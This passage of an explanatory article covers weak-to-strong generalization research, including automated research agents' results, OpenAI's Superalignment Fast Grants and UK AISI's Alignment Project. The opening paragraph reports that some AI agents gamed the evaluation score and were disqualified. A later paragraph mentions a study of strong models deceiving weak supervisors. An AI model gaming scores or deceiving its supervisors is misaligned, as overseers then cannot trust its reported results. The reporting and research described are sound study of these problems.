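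The comparison favours the agents somewhat. The two researchers were tuning earlier methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is meant for choosing between methods. Some agents gamed the score, and Anthropic says that those entries were detected and disqualified.

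Results on other tasks are therefore a better guide to what the agents discovered. The researchers applied two methods from the chat task to judging maths and code answers, allowing changes only to the settings.

| Method | PGR on maths | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method from the chat task | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Made results worse |

Even 0.47 was about twice the human baseline on code. The second method relied heavily on judgments the student made before any finetuning, which were much weaker on code than on maths. As the snapshot experiments would suggest, it failed because the student had too little knowledge of the task to correct its supervisor.

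Anthropic's news post describes the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain was within the noise, as a test of the agents' "most effective method". According to the technical post, the trial used a different method, which had scored 0.78 on the original chat task. Nobody has reported how the method that scored 0.97 performs at that scale, so the trial is weaker evidence against the agents' best work than the news post implies.

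In the method they tried on Sonnet 4, the researchers first ask the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both answer orders. They compare the student's preferences with the weak labels to estimate where the supervisor is likely to be wrong, and produce corrected labels. The student trains on the corrected labels, its new predictions help to correct them again, and the cycle runs twice.

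In that trial, the base model's initial preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge because they only asked it to choose A or B, without reasoning first. They may be right, but the practical test that Burns and colleagues proposed still hasn't been met at production scale.

Wen and colleagues recommend that future agents work across several domains and that researchers test the agents' methods on new datasets. Anthropic took similar precautions in a separate study of automated researchers. For each alignment failure, agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and Anthropic withheld another benchmark from them for the final test.

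These precautions still depend on having correct answers somewhere. The agents in the weak-to-strong study never saw the labels directly, but the scores that guided their search came from those labels. On questions beyond human judgement, there would be no such scores. Anthropic hopes that a method that works across many checkable domains could train AI researchers to evaluate work that is harder to check. That would mean trusting the method to generalize again, this time to the harder work.

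## What did the $10 million grants programme fund?

The Superalignment Fast Grants funded about 50 outside research projects on making superhuman AI safe. Weak-to-strong generalization was only one of the eligible topics. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a list of the projects, so outsiders can identify only a few of them, from university press releases and the acknowledgements in papers.

### The terms

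OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, according to its announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*. The grants ran for one to two years, according to *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a University of Technology Sydney notice to its researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing power and research costs. OpenAI set an application deadline of 18 February 2024 and promised answers within four weeks of it.

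Applicants needed no experience in alignment research, because OpenAI wanted to bring new people into the field. Burns had made a similar pitch to machine learning researchers in his preview talk, telling them that weak-to-strong experiments needed little computing power and were closer to ordinary machine learning than any other alignment work he knew of.

OpenAI was particularly interested in these directions, though it was open to others:

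- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** understanding and controlling what strong models learn from weak supervision.
- **Interpretability:** working out what happens inside a model, for example to build a lie detector for AI.
- **Scalable oversight:** using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems' work on complex tasks.
- **Honesty:** getting models to report what they know truthfully.
- **Chain-of-thought faithfulness:** checking whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer.
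- **Adversarial robustness:** keeping a model reliable when someone designs inputs to make it fail.
- **Evals and testbeds:** building tests of model behaviour and controlled settings for trying out safety methods.

In its answers to applicants' questions, OpenAI asked grantees only for a brief email every quarter, and it expected them to make their results public at the end. It hoped to pay student fellows their computing money directly so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to spend it. It also planned a shared Slack workspace and office hours with its researchers.

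### Who paid

OpenAI launched the programme "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google, but did not say how much each contributed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who helped set up the grants at OpenAI, thanked Schmidt "for the support" in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a short post on his blog, For Our Posterity. A commenter in an online discussion of the launch wrote that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI only publicised and ran the programme. The commenter gave no evidence for the figure, and no firmer account of the split seems to be public. Schmidt's side clearly paid something, so the $10 million was not all OpenAI's own spending.

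The plan had also changed just before the launch. In the preview talk earlier that week, Burns announced $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work on the paper over the following year. According to a note on the talk's transcript, OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants. The two sums make up more than $9 million of the final $10 million.

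The prizes would have rewarded finished work specifically on weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI instead gave out the same money as grants, before the research was done and for any of the listed directions. This helped researchers who couldn't afford to work first and hope for a prize later, but OpenAI no longer had any money reserved for follow-up work on its paper.

### How many projects received money

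The only selection figures come from a September 2024 press release by the University of Virginia's engineering school, which reported that the programme had funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or 1.9%. Yu Meng, an AI researcher at the school, received one of the grants, worth $200,000.

With a $10 million budget and a minimum grant of $100,000, OpenAI could have funded at most 100 proposals, or 3.7% of those it received. To answer every applicant within four weeks, it would have had to decide on about 96 proposals a day.

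If OpenAI spent the full $10 million on 50 awards, the average was $200,000, the same as Meng's grant. That is close to the bottom of the advertised range, so there can't have been many large awards. A single $2 million grant would have left an average of about $163,000 for the other 49. OpenAI doesn't seem to have confirmed that it spent the whole budget.

Meng's project concerned how to keep improving the training of AI systems as they become more capable. Part of the plan was to compare training data from people and from AI models, since models might eventually give guidance as good as a person's. This is relevant to weak-to-strong generalization because AI that provides reliable training data would reduce the need for human supervision. The release describes the plan but gives no results.

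WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reports that Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, received $133,000 from OpenAI to study how and when weak human supervision can improve strong models. This was probably another Fast Grant, because the subject and amount both fit, but the university doesn't name the programme.

Ho's project would address one of the main gaps in OpenAI's experiment, which used small models in place of people. The university explains the idea using chess, where a weaker player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a world champion, because the champion's games rarely reach the positions that the weaker player faces. Ho wanted to know whether human supervision could help a stronger model in a similar way. The comparison is loose because the human supervisor in Ho's project would be weaker than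 the model, unlike the chess player's teacher.

### What the funded papers found

An OpenAI "Superalignment Fast" grant partly supported the theory paper by Lang and colleagues. The paper's argument depends on wrongly labelled examples having correctly labelled neighbours. It also covers examples that the supervisor leaves unlabelled because it has no rule for them or its confidence is too low.

Earlier theory did not explain how students correct wrong labels or succeed on unlabelled examples. Lang and colleagues show this with a simple two-class case. If the supervisor is wrong on a fraction α of the examples it labels, an older bound limits the student's error on the labelled examples only to 4α(1 − α). When the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, the bound allows the student to be wrong 64% of the time. The bound also counts every unlabelled example as a mistake, although a student that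 guessed would get half of them right.

They tested their bounds on IMDb film reviews. The supervisor was their rule based on the words "incredible" and "horrible". The rule gave no label when a review used both words equally often or used neither. The student was a linear classifier trained on a pretrained model's representation of the text.

The bounds depend on expansion, which measures how closely the correctly labelled reviews are connected to the wrongly labelled ones. Lang and colleagues counted two reviews as neighbours if one could be a paraphrase of the other, and used language models to generate the paraphrases. If the expansion is 0.85, for example, a group containing 20% of the correctly labelled reviews has neighbours among at least 17% of the wrongly labelled ones. The student's errors below are the worst from five training runs.

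| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Rule's error on reviews it labelled | 11% | 33% |
| Bound on the student's error on these reviews | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error on these reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Bound on the student's error on unlabelled reviews | 37% | 33% |
| Student's actual error on unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

The theory correctly separated the case where the student improved on the rule from the case where it didn't. On negative reviews, expansion was high and the student made far fewer mistakes than the rule. On positive reviews, expansion was lower and the student did slightly worse than the rule in its worst run. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews the rule had left unlabelled.

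The test was small, using one dataset and one very simple supervisor. Finding the group of reviews with the lowest expansion is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues searched for it by retraining the student on many random samples. They could have missed a group with lower expansion, so the bounds in the table are estimates, not guarantees. The paper doesn't introduce a new training method, but it suggests training the student to fit the weak labels while keeping its answers as stable as possible across neighbouring examples.

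The project probably began before the grant. The paper appeared in May 2024, about two months after applicants were due to hear back, and it also acknowledges three grants from the US National Science Foundation and a graduate fellowship. OpenAI's money may have helped finish the work or supported what its authors did next.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of technical research that could help people govern AI, has a weaker link to the grants. One of its co-authors acknowledges an OpenAI Superalignment grant alongside support from Stanford Data Science. The grant supported that researcher, not necessarily the survey, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI set out to fund governance research, which wasn't among its listed directions.

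Plenty of research that builds on OpenAI's paper had other funding. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examines whether strong students might deceive their weak supervisors, one of the most worrying ways the method could fail. It acknowledges support only from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the Beijing Nova Program. OpenAI released code with its paper, and small versions of the experiment are cheap to run, so researchers could work on the problem without a grant. The number of weak-to-strong papers since 2023 is therefore a poor measure of what the programme achieved.

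### After the Superalignment team

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, about two months after applicants were due to hear back, so most of the funded research must have been done without the team that commissioned it. At least Meng's grant continued, since UVA Engineering described it as current that September. It isn't clear whether the office hours and other contact with OpenAI's researchers continued.

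OpenAI had hoped to extend the student fellowship if the first year went well, but there is no sign of a second round of fellowships or grants. Two-year projects that began in spring 2024 would have ended by about spring 2026, so most of the results should now be public, but outsiders cannot check this without a list of grantees.

OpenAI later supported outside alignment research through another organisation's programme. On 19 February 2026, as Business Today (2026) reported, it announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection process and would only pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. The contribution, about £5.6 million, made up roughly a fifth of the fund.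 Schmidt Sciences, another of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations, had backed the fund since its launch in July 2025.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the results of the first round, which allow a rough comparison with the Fast Grants:

| | Superalignment Fast Grants | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Money announced | $10 million | £27 million, from all backers |
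| Usual size of an award | $100,000 to $2 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applications | 2,700 | More than 800 |
| Projects funded | 50 | 60 |
| Success rate | 1.9% | At most 7.5% |
| Public list of awards | None found | Yes |

The Alignment Project also selected grantees more slowly than OpenAI did. UK AISI assessed every submission and shortlisted 101, then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. OpenAI designed its 2024 process to be quick and simple, and advised applicants to keep their main application short. This suited newcomers with a promising idea, but it would have given reviewers less information.

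OpenAI's reasons for funding outsiders had also changed. The research directions it listed in 2023 were close to the Superalignment team's own agenda. In 2026 it argued that independent researchers should explore ideas that might not fit any one company's plans, in case today's main methods fail to scale.

The projects that UK AISI highlighted fit that description. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI remembers could shape its behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce.
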